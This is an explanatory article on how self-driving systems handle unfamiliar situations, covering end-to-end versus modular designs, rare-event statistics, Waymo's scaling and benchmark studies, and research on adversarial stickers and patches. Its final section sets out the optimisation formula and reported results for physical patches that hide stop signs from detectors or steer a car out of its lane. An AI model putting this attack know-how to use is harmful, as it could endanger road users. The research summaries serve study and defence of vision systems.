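# Self-driving systems in unfamiliar situations: adversarial stickers, rare events and new cities

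## How driving systems learn from logs, and what counts as an unfamiliar situation

A self-driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that steer, brake and accelerate a car in place of a person. Much of that software now learns its behaviour from driving logs, which are recordings of sensor data and vehicle movements from earlier trips. These logs can be enormous. In 2026, Waymo published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel.

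No log contains every scene, though. It may lack a sign with a decal stuck on it, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or roads in a new country where people drive on the other side. Whether such a scene causes trouble depends a good deal on how the system works internally. An ordinary stop sign can illustrate the main parts.

### One stop sign, from camera to brake

A car approaches a stop sign at a junction while a cyclist comes from the left. In the classic, modular design, separate programs process the scene, each passing its result to the next.

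A self-driving car first measures its surroundings with sensors. Cameras capture colour and lettering, lidar measures distance by bouncing lasers off surfaces, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo uses all three, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. A localisation program then matches the measurements against a stored map to work out the car's position. Many companies use high-definition maps, which record lanes, lines and signs in fine detail. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), these maps reduce the amount of perception needed on board.

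Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects, such as a stop sign 40 metres ahead or a cyclist on the left moving at a certain speed. Engineers almost always use a neural network for this step and train it on images in which people or other programs have marked the objects. Prediction forecasts where the cyclist will be over the next several seconds. Engineers usually train this step too, using records of how cyclists and drivers moved.

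Planning chooses a path and a speed, and it still commonly uses written rules. Autoware, an open-source driving system, documents its rule for this scene in *Stop Line*. When the car's lane contains a stop line, a module stops the car a set margin before the line, holds it there for a set number of seconds and then lets it continue. Engineers choose the margin and the waiting time without using training data. The rule also doesn't depend on a camera recognising the sign. The module belongs to a larger program, Autoware's *Behavior Velocity Planner*, which takes the stored map as an input. According to Autoware's guide for map-makers, a stop line drawn in the map has no effect unless the map-maker links it to a traffic rule, such as a stop sign. Control, the last step, turns the planned path into steering angles and brake pressure, mostly with ordinary engineering equations.

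Such a rule would stop the car at a mapped sign that someone had painted over, but not at one that a road crew put up an hour ago, unless another part of the system detected the new sign. Waymo uses its map less strictly, as an input alongside the sensors, so that the computer can devote more processing to whatever has changed (Waymo's example is a temporary stop sign). A car may therefore run a stop sign because its perception network misread the sign, its map was out of date, a written rule contained a badly chosen number or the brake command was faulty. Only the first of these bears directly on how well a system generalises from logs.

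### Modular and end-to-end designs

The main weakness of the modular design is the handover between modules. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that perception modules may optimise detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and that information can be lost between sensor and planner. For example, a box labelled "cyclist" may not record that the rider is looking over her shoulder.

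An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path. ALVINN, an early neural network, mapped road images to steering commands, and in 2016 PilotNet steered a real car from a front camera after training on human driving. Recent models usually output a path instead of a steering command, because a separate program can check a path for collisions before the car follows it. Many also keep recognisable stages inside the network. UniAD, a research model from 2023, still has stages for detection, tracking and prediction, but organises them all around the final plan.

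The label "end-to-end" therefore reveals less about a system's design than the public argument over it suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, who treats the term as the name of a training strategy that is compatible with modules. Training passes the error in the final output backwards through the whole network and adjusts every module.

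Waymo's own system meets that standard. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes two networks. A fast one fuses camera, lidar and radar data. A slower vision-language model, which handles images and text together, is used for scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane is clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict other road users' behaviour and propose a path. A separate validation layer checks that path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer AI-based, so it is more than a list of written rules.

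Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further than Waymo towards a single network. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. The article notes that this conclusion suits a company with Waymo's head start. The dispute remains open, though Understanding AI says both sides probably exaggerate the difference. Wayve's diagram of its supposedly unified model, for example, includes a "safety expert sub-system".

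A failure is easier to explain when the system has a separate perception module, because engineers can check whether the module's output listed the stop sign. With a single network, they may know only that the planned path ran straight through the junction.

### Learning by imitation

Engineers train planners of either design mainly by imitation, and logs suit this because they record what happened next. To train a prediction module, engineers give it the cyclist's position at one moment and score its forecast against where the cyclist was three seconds later. They train a planner or an end-to-end model the same way, using the car's own path. Let o stand for what the system has to go on at some moment (sensor data, map, intended route), τ for the path the human driver then took, and f(o) for the path the network proposes. The simplest version, called behaviour cloning, adjusts the network's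 internal numbers to minimise the average of ‖f(o) − τ‖², the squared distance between the two paths, across the log.

After training on enough recorded stops, the network plans a stop when a stop sign comes into view, although nobody wrote a rule for it. It is less certain which cues the network has learned to use. Red octagons, white lines, junctions and slowing cars appear together in the logs, and a network can reach a low error by relying on any of them. Guan and colleagues warn of models that rely too heavily on the car's own motion and too little on what the cameras show. A car that is already braking will probably keep braking, so a network can score well by predicting that without using the sign.

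A logged path also reflects only one driver's choice. When turning across traffic, one driver may wait while another creeps forward, and a network that averages the two may do something neither driver would.

A worse problem arises when the network drives, because its errors compound. Careful drivers seldom drift half out of their lane, so the logs hold few examples of recovering. A small steering error puts the car in a position that the training data barely covers, which makes the next plan worse, and this continues until the car leaves its route or hits something. The training data for ChauffeurNet, a 2019 model, included artificial disturbances so that the model had recoveries to copy.

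*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) lists reinforcement learning as the other main approach to end-to-end driving. The network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a scoring program rewards or penalises the results. Waymo uses this approach too, and also trains on logs of its own driverless trips, which now cover far more miles than its human-driven ones. Software flags poor driving in those logs, and the company generates better alternatives for the network to learn from.

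Compounding error also explains why two kinds of test can give different results. Open-loop testing compares the system's planned path with a recorded drive. It is easy to run and repeat, but the recorded traffic never reacts and the car never has to recover from its own mistakes. Waymo likens open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay. Closed-loop testing lets the system's actions change what happens next. Most of it takes place in simulators, whose images and traffic may not match real ones.

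### Who is driving, and where

Two cars with similar software can provide different evidence if their makers leave different parts of the driving to people. With driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human supervises. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the US road safety regulator, places this at Level 2 on the industry's scale and defines the human as a driver who must stay fully engaged throughout. At Level 3, the person can stop driving but must take over on request. At Level 4, a driverless system does all the driving within its limits, and anyone inside is a passenger.

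In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the scale, rejects the marketing term "Level 2-Plus" because the scale has no in-between levels. A system's level depends on the role its design gives the human. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on but is still the driver. A crash under driver assistance may therefore involve both a software error and a person who failed to catch it.

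Systems also have an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and areas their makers intend them for. Wendling gives the example of a feature that works only on mapped, access-controlled freeways and returns control to the driver at the exit. If a company excludes snow from the domain, bad driving in snow is weak evidence against the company's claims. But the system still has to detect when it has left its domain, and a storm can change conditions enough to put it outside within minutes.

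In remote assistance, staff elsewhere answer queries from a driverless car or suggest a path, but do not steer it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones. The software sends a query about which lane the cones close, and a staff member checks the camera feeds and replies. In harder cases, the staff member proposes a path, which the software can use or reject. In remote driving, by contrast, a person operates the steering and brakes over a wireless link.

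Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars, and that they do not watch the cars continuously. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Koopman objects that these staff are human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full remote operators. The staff cannot always help. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car that could not handle the situation blocked an ambulance until a police officer got in and drove it away.

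Remote assistance also makes successes harder to interpret, because an onlooker who sees a driverless car get through a strange scene cannot tell whether the software or a remote human operator worked out what to do.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar situation

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it encounters in use. The logs are samples from a probability distribution p(o, τ) over observations o and suitable paths τ, and the standard guarantees of learning theory cover only new samples from the same distribution. The distribution of observations, p(o), may change, so that the car encounters observations that barely appear in the logs. Or the distribution of suitable paths for a given observation, p(τ | o), may change, so that an observation that appears thousands of times in the logs now requires a different path.

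Suppose somebody puts a printed sticker on the stop sign. The car should still stop, and most of the scene looks the same as before. This case differs from other unfamiliar situations because a person, usually with the help of a computer search, picked the sticker's pattern to make a vision model misread the sign. Ordinary traffic may almost never produce such an input, but anyone who wants one can print it. The sticker mainly tests perception, in the worst case among scenes close to a familiar one.

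An unfamiliar situation can arise without anyone trying to fool the car, as when a police officer at a junction holds up a hand against a green light. The logs contain officers and a vast number of green lights, but few moments when an officer overrules one. The car may drive on even if its network detects the officer perfectly, because it must also work out what the gesture means and which instruction takes priority. Waymo gives an officer's hand signals at a collision as an example of situations "far outside its standard training data", where it relies on its vision-language model for hints. Simulation can supply some of what the logs lack. Waymo (2026) describes generating scenes with a tornado or an elephant, which almost never appear in real driving.

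A car trained in Phoenix and shipped to London faces a different kind of unfamiliar situation, because left-hand traffic is new to the car but present at every junction. Lanes and cars look much as they did in Arizona, but oncoming traffic is on the other side and the correct lane to turn into has switched, so the change is mostly in p(τ | o). How hard that is to fix depends on where the system stores the convention. Autoware's map guide has drawings for left-hand traffic, with instructions to swap left and right for right-hand traffic. A network that learned to keep right from millions of miles of logs has no explicit rule that an engineer can edit in the same way. However, every trip in London supplies new examples of keeping left, while examples of officers at green lights are much harder to collect.

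These situations strain different parts of the system, so a system that fails at one may not fail at another. A car that uses a stored map to decide where to stop may halt correctly at the stickered sign and then drive past the officer, who is not on the map. Engineers may harden a perception network against printed patterns without improving the car's choice of lane in London. A system could also adapt to London after a modest amount of local driving but remain easy to fool with a sticker, since ordinary driving in any city exposes it to few patterns designed to fool it. The situations can overlap. For example, an officer's signals in a foreign country are both rare and local. A single weakness, such as reliance on superficial cues, could also cause failures in every kind of situation, but showing this would require evidence from each.

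By a common estimate, people learn to drive in tens of hours, and many later drive in towns and countries that are new to them. When a system learns to drive from very large logs, does its skill carry over to new situations as a person's does?

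## Why more logged miles still leave rare situations uncovered

If a driving system fails in scenes missing from its logs, the obvious remedy is to record more driving, though probability theory shows that this can be a slow way to capture the missing scenes. Only experiments can show how a trained network behaves in the scenes that are still missing.

### Showing that a fleet is safe

If a fleet causes λ deaths per mile on average and the deaths occur independently, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or n ≈ 3/λ. After that many miles without a death, an analyst can reject a death rate of λ or higher with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that an event happens at most once in a million miles, a fleet must drive about three million miles without one.

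In the early 2010s, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. With that rate as λ, the rule gives about 275 million miles without a death. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars for RAND, a US policy research organisation. They estimated that the cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concluded that test drives alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the 275 million miles, and 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

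Once a fleet does cause deaths, it needs to drive more miles, because a stable estimate of its death rate requires many deaths. Measuring the rate to within 20%, again at 95% confidence, takes about 96 deaths (1.96/√96 ≈ 0.2), or 8.8 billion miles at the American rate. These calculations also assume that the cars, roads and software don't change, but companies keep updating their software.

All of this concerns proof, and a system could be safe long before anyone could prove it by counting deaths. The same formula also describes what a log contains, with a particular kind of scene in place of a death.

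### Counting what a log has missed

Suppose there are 10,000 types of rare scene, such as a mattress sliding off a van or a horse loose on a slip road, and a car meets each type once per 10 million miles on average. Hardly any driver would ever see the horse, but a car would meet one of these scenes about every 1,000 miles. The industry uses the term "long tail" for this large set of situations, which are individually rare but collectively come up regularly.

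Suppose there are 10,000 types of rare situation, and each occurs on average once every 10 million miles. If a company records 20 million miles, the chance that a given type never appears in the log is e^(−2), or 13.5%, so about 1,353 types will be missing. A car will meet one of those missing types about every 7,400 miles, which is less than many motorists drive in a year.

In this example, doubling the log would leave only about 183 types missing, and a car would meet one of them every 54,600 miles. Coverage improves this quickly because the example treats every type as equally common. In real driving, some types of scene are much rarer than others, and some are rarer still.

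In a simple power-law model of such a tail, the type at rank k, counting from the most common, occurs c/k² times per mile, where c is a constant. A log of n miles will contain most types that occur more than once per n miles, which are those up to about rank √(cn). The types beyond that rank have a combined frequency of roughly c/√(cn), or √(c/n), per mile. (Adding up the probabilities properly multiplies this by about 0.89.) The rate of meeting unseen types therefore falls only in proportion to 1/√n. The table starts both versions at the same point.

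| Length of log | Miles between unseen types, all equally common | Miles between unseen types, power law with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million miles | 7,400 | 7,400 |
| 40 million miles | 54,600 | 10,400 |
| 80 million miles | 3 million | 14,800 |

Under the power law, the company would need about 1.1 billion miles to reach the 54,600 it reached with 40 million in the easy case. The result depends heavily on the exponent s. When s is above 1, the rate of encounters with unseen types falls as n^(−(1−1/s)), so with s = 1.25, a log ten times as long would cut that rate by only 37%.

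Engineers don't know these frequencies in advance, but they can estimate the size of the gap from the log itself. The Good-Turing estimate uses the types that appear exactly once. If a log contains N encounters with rare scenes, and N₁ types appear only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about N₁/N. In the invented example, the 20-million-mile log would contain about 20,000 encounters and 2,707 types that appear once, which gives 13.5%, the correct chance. The method works because a type that appears once could easily have appeared zero times. A type with frequency f appears exactly once with probability nf·e^(−nf), which is n times its contribution to the rate of encounters with unseen types.

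The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. If a mattress at night is a different type from a mattress by day, and a wet mattress from a dry one, nearly every encounter is new and N₁/N approaches 1. If all of them are "obstacle in lane", the gap almost vanishes. The useful types would group scenes that the network handles alike, and engineers can only find out which scenes those are by testing the network.

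### Unseen scenes and failed scenes

The arithmetic so far counts every encounter with an unseen type as a failure. That would be right for a system that only searched its log for a matching scene, but a network that generalises may handle many scenes it has never met. If it mishandles a share q of them and meets unseen types at a rate U, it fails on unseen types at a rate of qU. With q at 1%, the car in the invented example would fail on an unseen type every 740,000 miles instead of every 7,400.

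Human drivers are an obvious counterexample to q = 1, the assumption that a driver fails at every unseen scene. Someone with 1,000 miles of experience has met roughly one of the 10,000 invented rare scenes, so under that assumption they would keep failing at a rare scene about every 1,000 miles. Most new drivers do far better, presumably because they can brake for a large object in the lane without having seen that particular object before.

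The assumption can also understate failures. The system may mishandle a type of scene that is in the log, because three examples of a horse barely affect an error averaged over millions of ordinary moments. The full failure rate in rare scenes is therefore qU + rS, where S is the rate of meeting rare types that are in the log and r is the share of those that the system mishandles. Extra miles reduce U, but their effect on q and r has to be measured and could easily matter more.

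### What scaling up achieved at Waymo

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) trained 84 networks on logs from the company's human safety drivers. The logs covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving. The networks had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each network received five seconds of a scene and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users. The input was a list of positions, speeds, road lines and traffic lights, with no camera images, so the experiment tested learned prediction and planning, not perception.

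Prediction error fell as a power of the computing used in training, much as it does for language models. With ten times the computing, the best network was about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.75 times as many examples. With the same amount of computing, the best driving network was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed far more data. The researchers suspect that this is partly because a network needs many examples to learn the less common ways of driving.

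The networks that predicted better also drove better in simulation. The researchers briefly retrained the networks to follow a route, then tested them in 30-second scenarios with replayed and simulated road users. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as the computing used in training rose. Because the test was closed-loop, this result is more convincing than a smaller distance from a recorded path would be.

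The curves do flatten, however. The error L at computing budget C was fitted clearly better by L(C) = aC^b + L∞, with b below zero, than by a pure power law, which has no floor L∞. The floor might reflect real unpredictability, since a pedestrian at a kerb may or may not cross. It might also come from the limited dataset, overlapping examples or the rather basic input. Baniodeh and colleagues leave the cause open, and they caution that their budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a power law for the driving measures.

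These results are averages, which is their main weakness as evidence about rare scenes. The researchers picked varied and interesting scenarios for the simulation, but they report no separate result for rare ones. Ordinary driving makes up most of the logs, so the average error can keep falling while the system remains bad at handling rare events such as loose horses. The researchers also increased network size, data and computing together, so it is hard to tell what extra miles alone would achieve.

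Choosing which miles to add seems to help. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare scenarios improved a driving model more than adding random ones. The result makes sense because a random extra mile almost never contains anything rare.

### A test made of rare scenes

Waymo has since published *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for testing end-to-end driving models directly on rare situations. In a trial search of 6.39 million logged miles, software using written rules and a language model kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, or about 0.03% of the original driving. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in categories such as construction, debris and cars cutting in. One category, Spotlight, contains challenging scenes that staff chose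 after searching for unusual objects. Waymo withholds what happened next in 1,505 of the segments as a hidden test.

A model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a command such as "go left", and proposes a path for the next five seconds. A rare scene often has several acceptable paths, so it would be unfair to score the model by its distance from the recorded one. Raters therefore chose three possible paths for each scene and scored them from 0 to 10, taking off two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

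The rater feedback score compares a model's path with three rated paths. If the model's path stays close to a rated path, it gets that path's score, s. Beyond the allowed distance, it gets s × 0.1^(d−1), where d is the deviation divided by the allowance. At five seconds and ordinary speeds, the allowance is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres along the road. The model keeps the best result from the three paths, averaged over two moments, and never gets less than 4, even if it turns right when all three rated paths turn left.

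Scores have risen slightly. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) ranked first in Waymo's 2025 challenge with 7.99 on the hidden test. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079, and *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 8.110. The highest of these scores is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026), which used a modified version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5.

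For comparison, Rowe and colleagues scored the paths that Waymo's cars actually took and got 8.13. This doesn't show that the models now drive as well as people do in rare scenes, because the 8.13 comes from the validation segments, the models' scores come from the hidden test, and the recordings mix human and autonomous driving. An average can also hide serious failures. A model that got 8.6 in nine scenes and the minimum of 4 in the tenth would average 8.14. Models also still score lower on the hardest scenes. The smaller version of *DriveMA* got 8.060 overall but 7.251 on Spotlight.

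The supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) partly tests whether the score tracks safety. Waymo's researchers had a simulated car follow the rated paths while the surrounding traffic reacted. In 82% of cases, the path that raters liked best was also the best by measures such as collisions and leaving the road, compared with 51% for the path closest to the recording. This supports the raters' judgement of the paths they saw, but it doesn't test how the formula scores a model's path that lies between those paths.

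Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, checked whether models' own paths in 151 of the scenes added a threat that the recorded path did not have. They found an added threat in 65% of the paths from their own re-implementation of Poutine and 51% of those from RAP, another leading planner. Even among paths in the highest band of rater feedback scores, 40% added a threat.

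These percentages aren't crash rates. The annotators had instructions to flag every plausible threat, and their list of 32 kinds includes poor-quality driving as well as danger. People outside the project also labelled the scenes less consistently than its own researchers did. Threats in the collision category appeared in 17% of the Poutine paths and 9% of the RAP paths. Even these lower figures are too high for a good score to count as evidence of safety. The test is also open-loop, because simulating the sensors realistically would have cost too much.

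### Generating the missing scenes

Developers can use simulators to generate situations that are too rare to collect by driving. Even if a car would encounter an elephant only once in a billion miles, a simulator could generate a thousand such encounters within a day. Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D environments. A simulation can begin with a real recorded event and continue with generated camera and lidar data. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* quotes the company's claim that Genie's training on varied videos lets it "explore situations never directly observed by our fleet".

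With generated scenes, the number of examples a network can learn from no longer depends on how often a scene occurs on the road. But a person or program still has to choose which scenes to generate, and a type that nobody thinks of may stay missing. The scenes must also be accurate in the ways that matter for driving. A generated elephant that looks perfect but moves like a lorry could teach the car to leave the wrong gap, and the rarest scenes have the fewest recordings to check against. Driverless fleets have also failed at something as familiar as a school bus, so a failure to imagine the scene is not always the problem.

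The generators are improving predictably. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports more than 200 training runs of models that generate driving video. The researchers used the smaller runs to predict the error of a 9-billion-parameter model to within 3.6%. Showing a model the same recordings repeatedly worked about as well as showing it new ones, so the amount of data, 5,500 hours, was not yet the limiting factor. These results are encouraging for simulated video, but they don't measure how a car drives after training on it.

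The most useful experiment would be to train the same driving system with and without generated scenes, then compare the two versions on real rare events absent from both training sets. Billions of simulated miles can't replace that comparison, because the same simulator fault can recur in every mile.

### Starting from a model trained on the web

A driving model could also start with knowledge from outside driving. Language models are trained on web text and images that include elephants, floods and police officers in many contexts, even if no driving log contains them. Waymo's research model EMMA, an early attempt at this approach, started from Google's Gemini and handled planning, object detection and road understanding as language tasks. Xu and colleagues used a much simpler version as a baseline for their dataset. On an internal test, it scored 7.14 at first, 7.22 after training on the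 rare scenes and 7.30 with more cameras, so the rare scenes helped no more than the cameras did.

Rowe and colleagues give a more informative breakdown of Poutine, removing its components one at a time. They began with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. With no driving training, it scored 5.59 on the validation scenes, and a larger version scored 5.40. The ability to recognize unusual objects, such as elephants, is evidently not enough to choose where to steer.

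The model scored 7.74 after training on ordinary driving from another dataset and on none of Waymo's rare scenes. Adding 11 hours of the rare scenes raised the score to 8.12. This is direct evidence that a model doesn't necessarily fail in situations it hasn't seen, since most of the improvement came before it had trained on any of the long-tail data. A system that could only repeat its logs should have scored much lower. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 83 hours of ordinary driving may have included a few odd scenes and the score has the weaknesses described above.

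Adding written explanations to the training data raised the model's score by only 0.18, from 7.94 to 8.12. Having the model write out its reasoning before choosing a path lowered the score slightly, to 8.08.

Alpamayo also writes an explanation and then plans a path from it, and here the explanation does seem to help. Seo and Joa ran Alpamayo 1.5 in 300 simulated scenes and counted a scene as passed if the car stayed on the road and caused no collision. The original model passed 252 scenes and caused 13 collisions. Without the explanation, it passed 243 and caused 21. Seo and Joa then trained a small controller to adjust how strongly the explanation influenced the path, which raised the passes to 262 and cut the collisions to 7. They ran each scene only once per version, so the differences could partly be luck.

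The examples also show a new kind of failure. In one scene, the original model planned its path from a written explanation that called for a lane change the road did not allow. The fault lay in this written reasoning, which is learned and feeds the planner. More knowledge of the world won't help if the model's reasoning doesn't match the actual scene.

GGDriver is the strongest reason to doubt that language models are the key to handling rare scenes. It has no language model and learns by imitation, yet it scored 8.110, higher than Poutine and DriveMA, which both use one. It first proposes several paths, then finds the parts of the camera images each path would pass through and examines them closely before ranking the paths. This lets it pick up small details, such as a distant pedestrian, that a summary of the whole scene might lose. But its image network, DINOv2, had already been trained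 on a huge collection of general photographs before it was given any driving images, so GGDriver may owe some of its success in rare scenes to pictures unrelated to roads rather than to driving logs.

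## Experiments with stickers and signs on research models

Driving logs capture rare events, such as a loose horse on the road, only by chance, if at all. Researchers can also look for failures deliberately, by searching for a change to an ordinary scene that causes a trained network to make a mistake. Most of these experiments use road signs, and most test research models or open-source software, because the search is far easier when researchers can look inside the network.

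### How an adversarial patch works

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern or sticker that makes a vision model misread whatever it sits on or near. To design one, a program keeps the network fixed and adjusts the pattern's pixels to increase the network's error. This is a white-box attack, because the program needs full access to the network to calculate how each pixel affects the output.

A pattern designed for a single photograph may stop working when the camera moves. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a remedy called expectation over transformation, in which the program optimises the pattern's average effect over a whole range of views. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to road signs. In slightly simplified notation, their program looks for the pattern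 δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + N(M·δ) + E[ J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y* ) ]

Here δ is the change in colour at each point, and M is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern may appear and 0 everywhere else, which keeps the pattern on the sign. The first term measures the size of the change. A larger λ gives this term more weight and so produces a fainter pattern. The second term, N, rises when the pattern contains colours that a printer can't reproduce.

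The third term makes the network misread the sign. Here x is a photograph of the sign from a collection that covers many distances, angles and lighting conditions, and T turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in that photograph. The network f then labels the result. J measures how far its label is from y*, the wrong label the attacker wants, and E takes the average over all the photographs. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can instead maximise the average distance from the correct one.

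Because of the averaging, the pattern can't depend on fine detail that a camera picks up only at close range, so it is usually easy to see. Eykholt and colleagues shaped theirs to look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

### The stickered stop sign

The well-known stickered stop sign comes from the same study. The researchers trained a classifier, a network that identifies what is in a picture, on 17 common types of American road sign. It labelled 91% of its test images correctly. They then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to try to make the classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

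The researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The classifier read it as the speed limit in all 15 photographs. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and gave the classifier every tenth frame. It misread 84.8% of those frames as the speed limit. Without the stickers, it read the sign correctly every time.

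Other versions of the attack were less reliable. Stickers in the shape of words worked from only 10 of the 15 positions, and all five failures were within about three metres of the sign. Even the successful stickers sometimes fooled the classifier by only a small margin. From one position, it gave the speed limit 39% confidence and the stop sign 30%. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, misread the stickered sign in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames from the car.

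Learned perception failed, so the result bears on how networks generalise. However, the researchers had cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less carefully, the first classifier chose the speed limit 70% of the time on average, though it still gave a wrong answer of some kind 90% of the time. The experiment did not include a detector to find the sign in a street scene, a planner to act on the label, or a commercial car.

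### Whether movement defeats the sticker

That same summer, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving car sees a sign from constantly changing distances and angles. They argued that a pattern might fool the network at one distance, but the car would read the sign correctly in most frames and make the right decision.

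Lu and colleagues printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With one attack, a popular detector called YOLO found only 45% as many altered signs as clean ones at 0.5 metres, but 96% as many at 1.5 metres. With another attack, aimed at a classifier, the corresponding figure fell from 70% to 23% as the camera moved back. The experiment shows that a pattern works best at a particular distance, which may be near or far. The researchers used attacks that did not average over distances, and they acknowledged that somebody might yet find a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

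A few months later, the group tested Eykholt's stickered signs directly in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the original photographs and videos. Both detected the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

They explained this by the difference between a classifier and a detector. A detector has to find the sign before naming it, and the boxes it draws around objects are imprecise, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings to identify it. Eykholt's close cropping had removed much of the variation in distance and angle that the stickers were supposed to work under. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

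By December, the same group had found patterns that fooled detectors, and reported them in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues gave a fuller reply in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They attacked YOLO v2, which divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. One confident box is enough to reveal the sign, so a hiding attack, which makes a real sign go undetected, must keep the stop-sign probability low in every box. The researchers replaced J with the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and varied the sign's size and position in the images while optimising the pattern. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

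| Pattern | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| Full poster over the sign | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Full poster over the sign | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The last row shows a transfer attack, because the researchers designed the poster for YOLO v2 without using Faster R-CNN. Outdoors, the poster worked much less well on Faster R-CNN, though it still hid the sign in two out of every five frames. The tests covered distances of up to about nine metres, which is a short distance for a car to brake in.

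Later attacks extended the range. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) reports success rates of up to 92.4% against YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. It also describes appearing attacks, which make a detector report an object that isn't there. The appearing attacks combined one pattern for long range with another for short range, which is consistent with Lu's finding that a single pattern works best at a particular distance. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN consistently misidentified as other objects in drive-by tests. One of these signs, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), was detected as a person with high confidence.

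Lu and colleagues were right that movement protected against the 2017 stickers, but it gave little protection against patterns that researchers had optimised to work despite movement. All these experiments tested only the detector's output, not how a car would respond to it.

### A patch on the road surface

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, traced an error all the way from the camera to a collision. They attacked lane centring, a driver assistance feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. They chose OpenPilot, an open-source system in which a trained network finds the lane lines and a separate controller calculates the steering.

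OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn, so misreading one frame moves a car by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. The patch therefore has to mislead the network for many frames in a row, and the camera's view of the patch changes as the car drifts. To optimise the patch, Sato and colleagues calculated how the car would move after each frame and redrew the camera image to match. Their pattern looked like dirt on a road repair and left the real lane lines visible. In a survey, fewer than 15% of participants said they would take over the steering on seeing it.

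The researchers first added the patch digitally to 80 scenes from recorded drives. The car left its lane in at least 97.5% of them, after 0.9 seconds or less on average. An average driver takes about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard, so even an attentive driver might react too late. The patch had to be large to work reliably, succeeding every time at 36 metres long but only 66% of the time at 12 metres. In a driving simulator, a patch 70 metres long made the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

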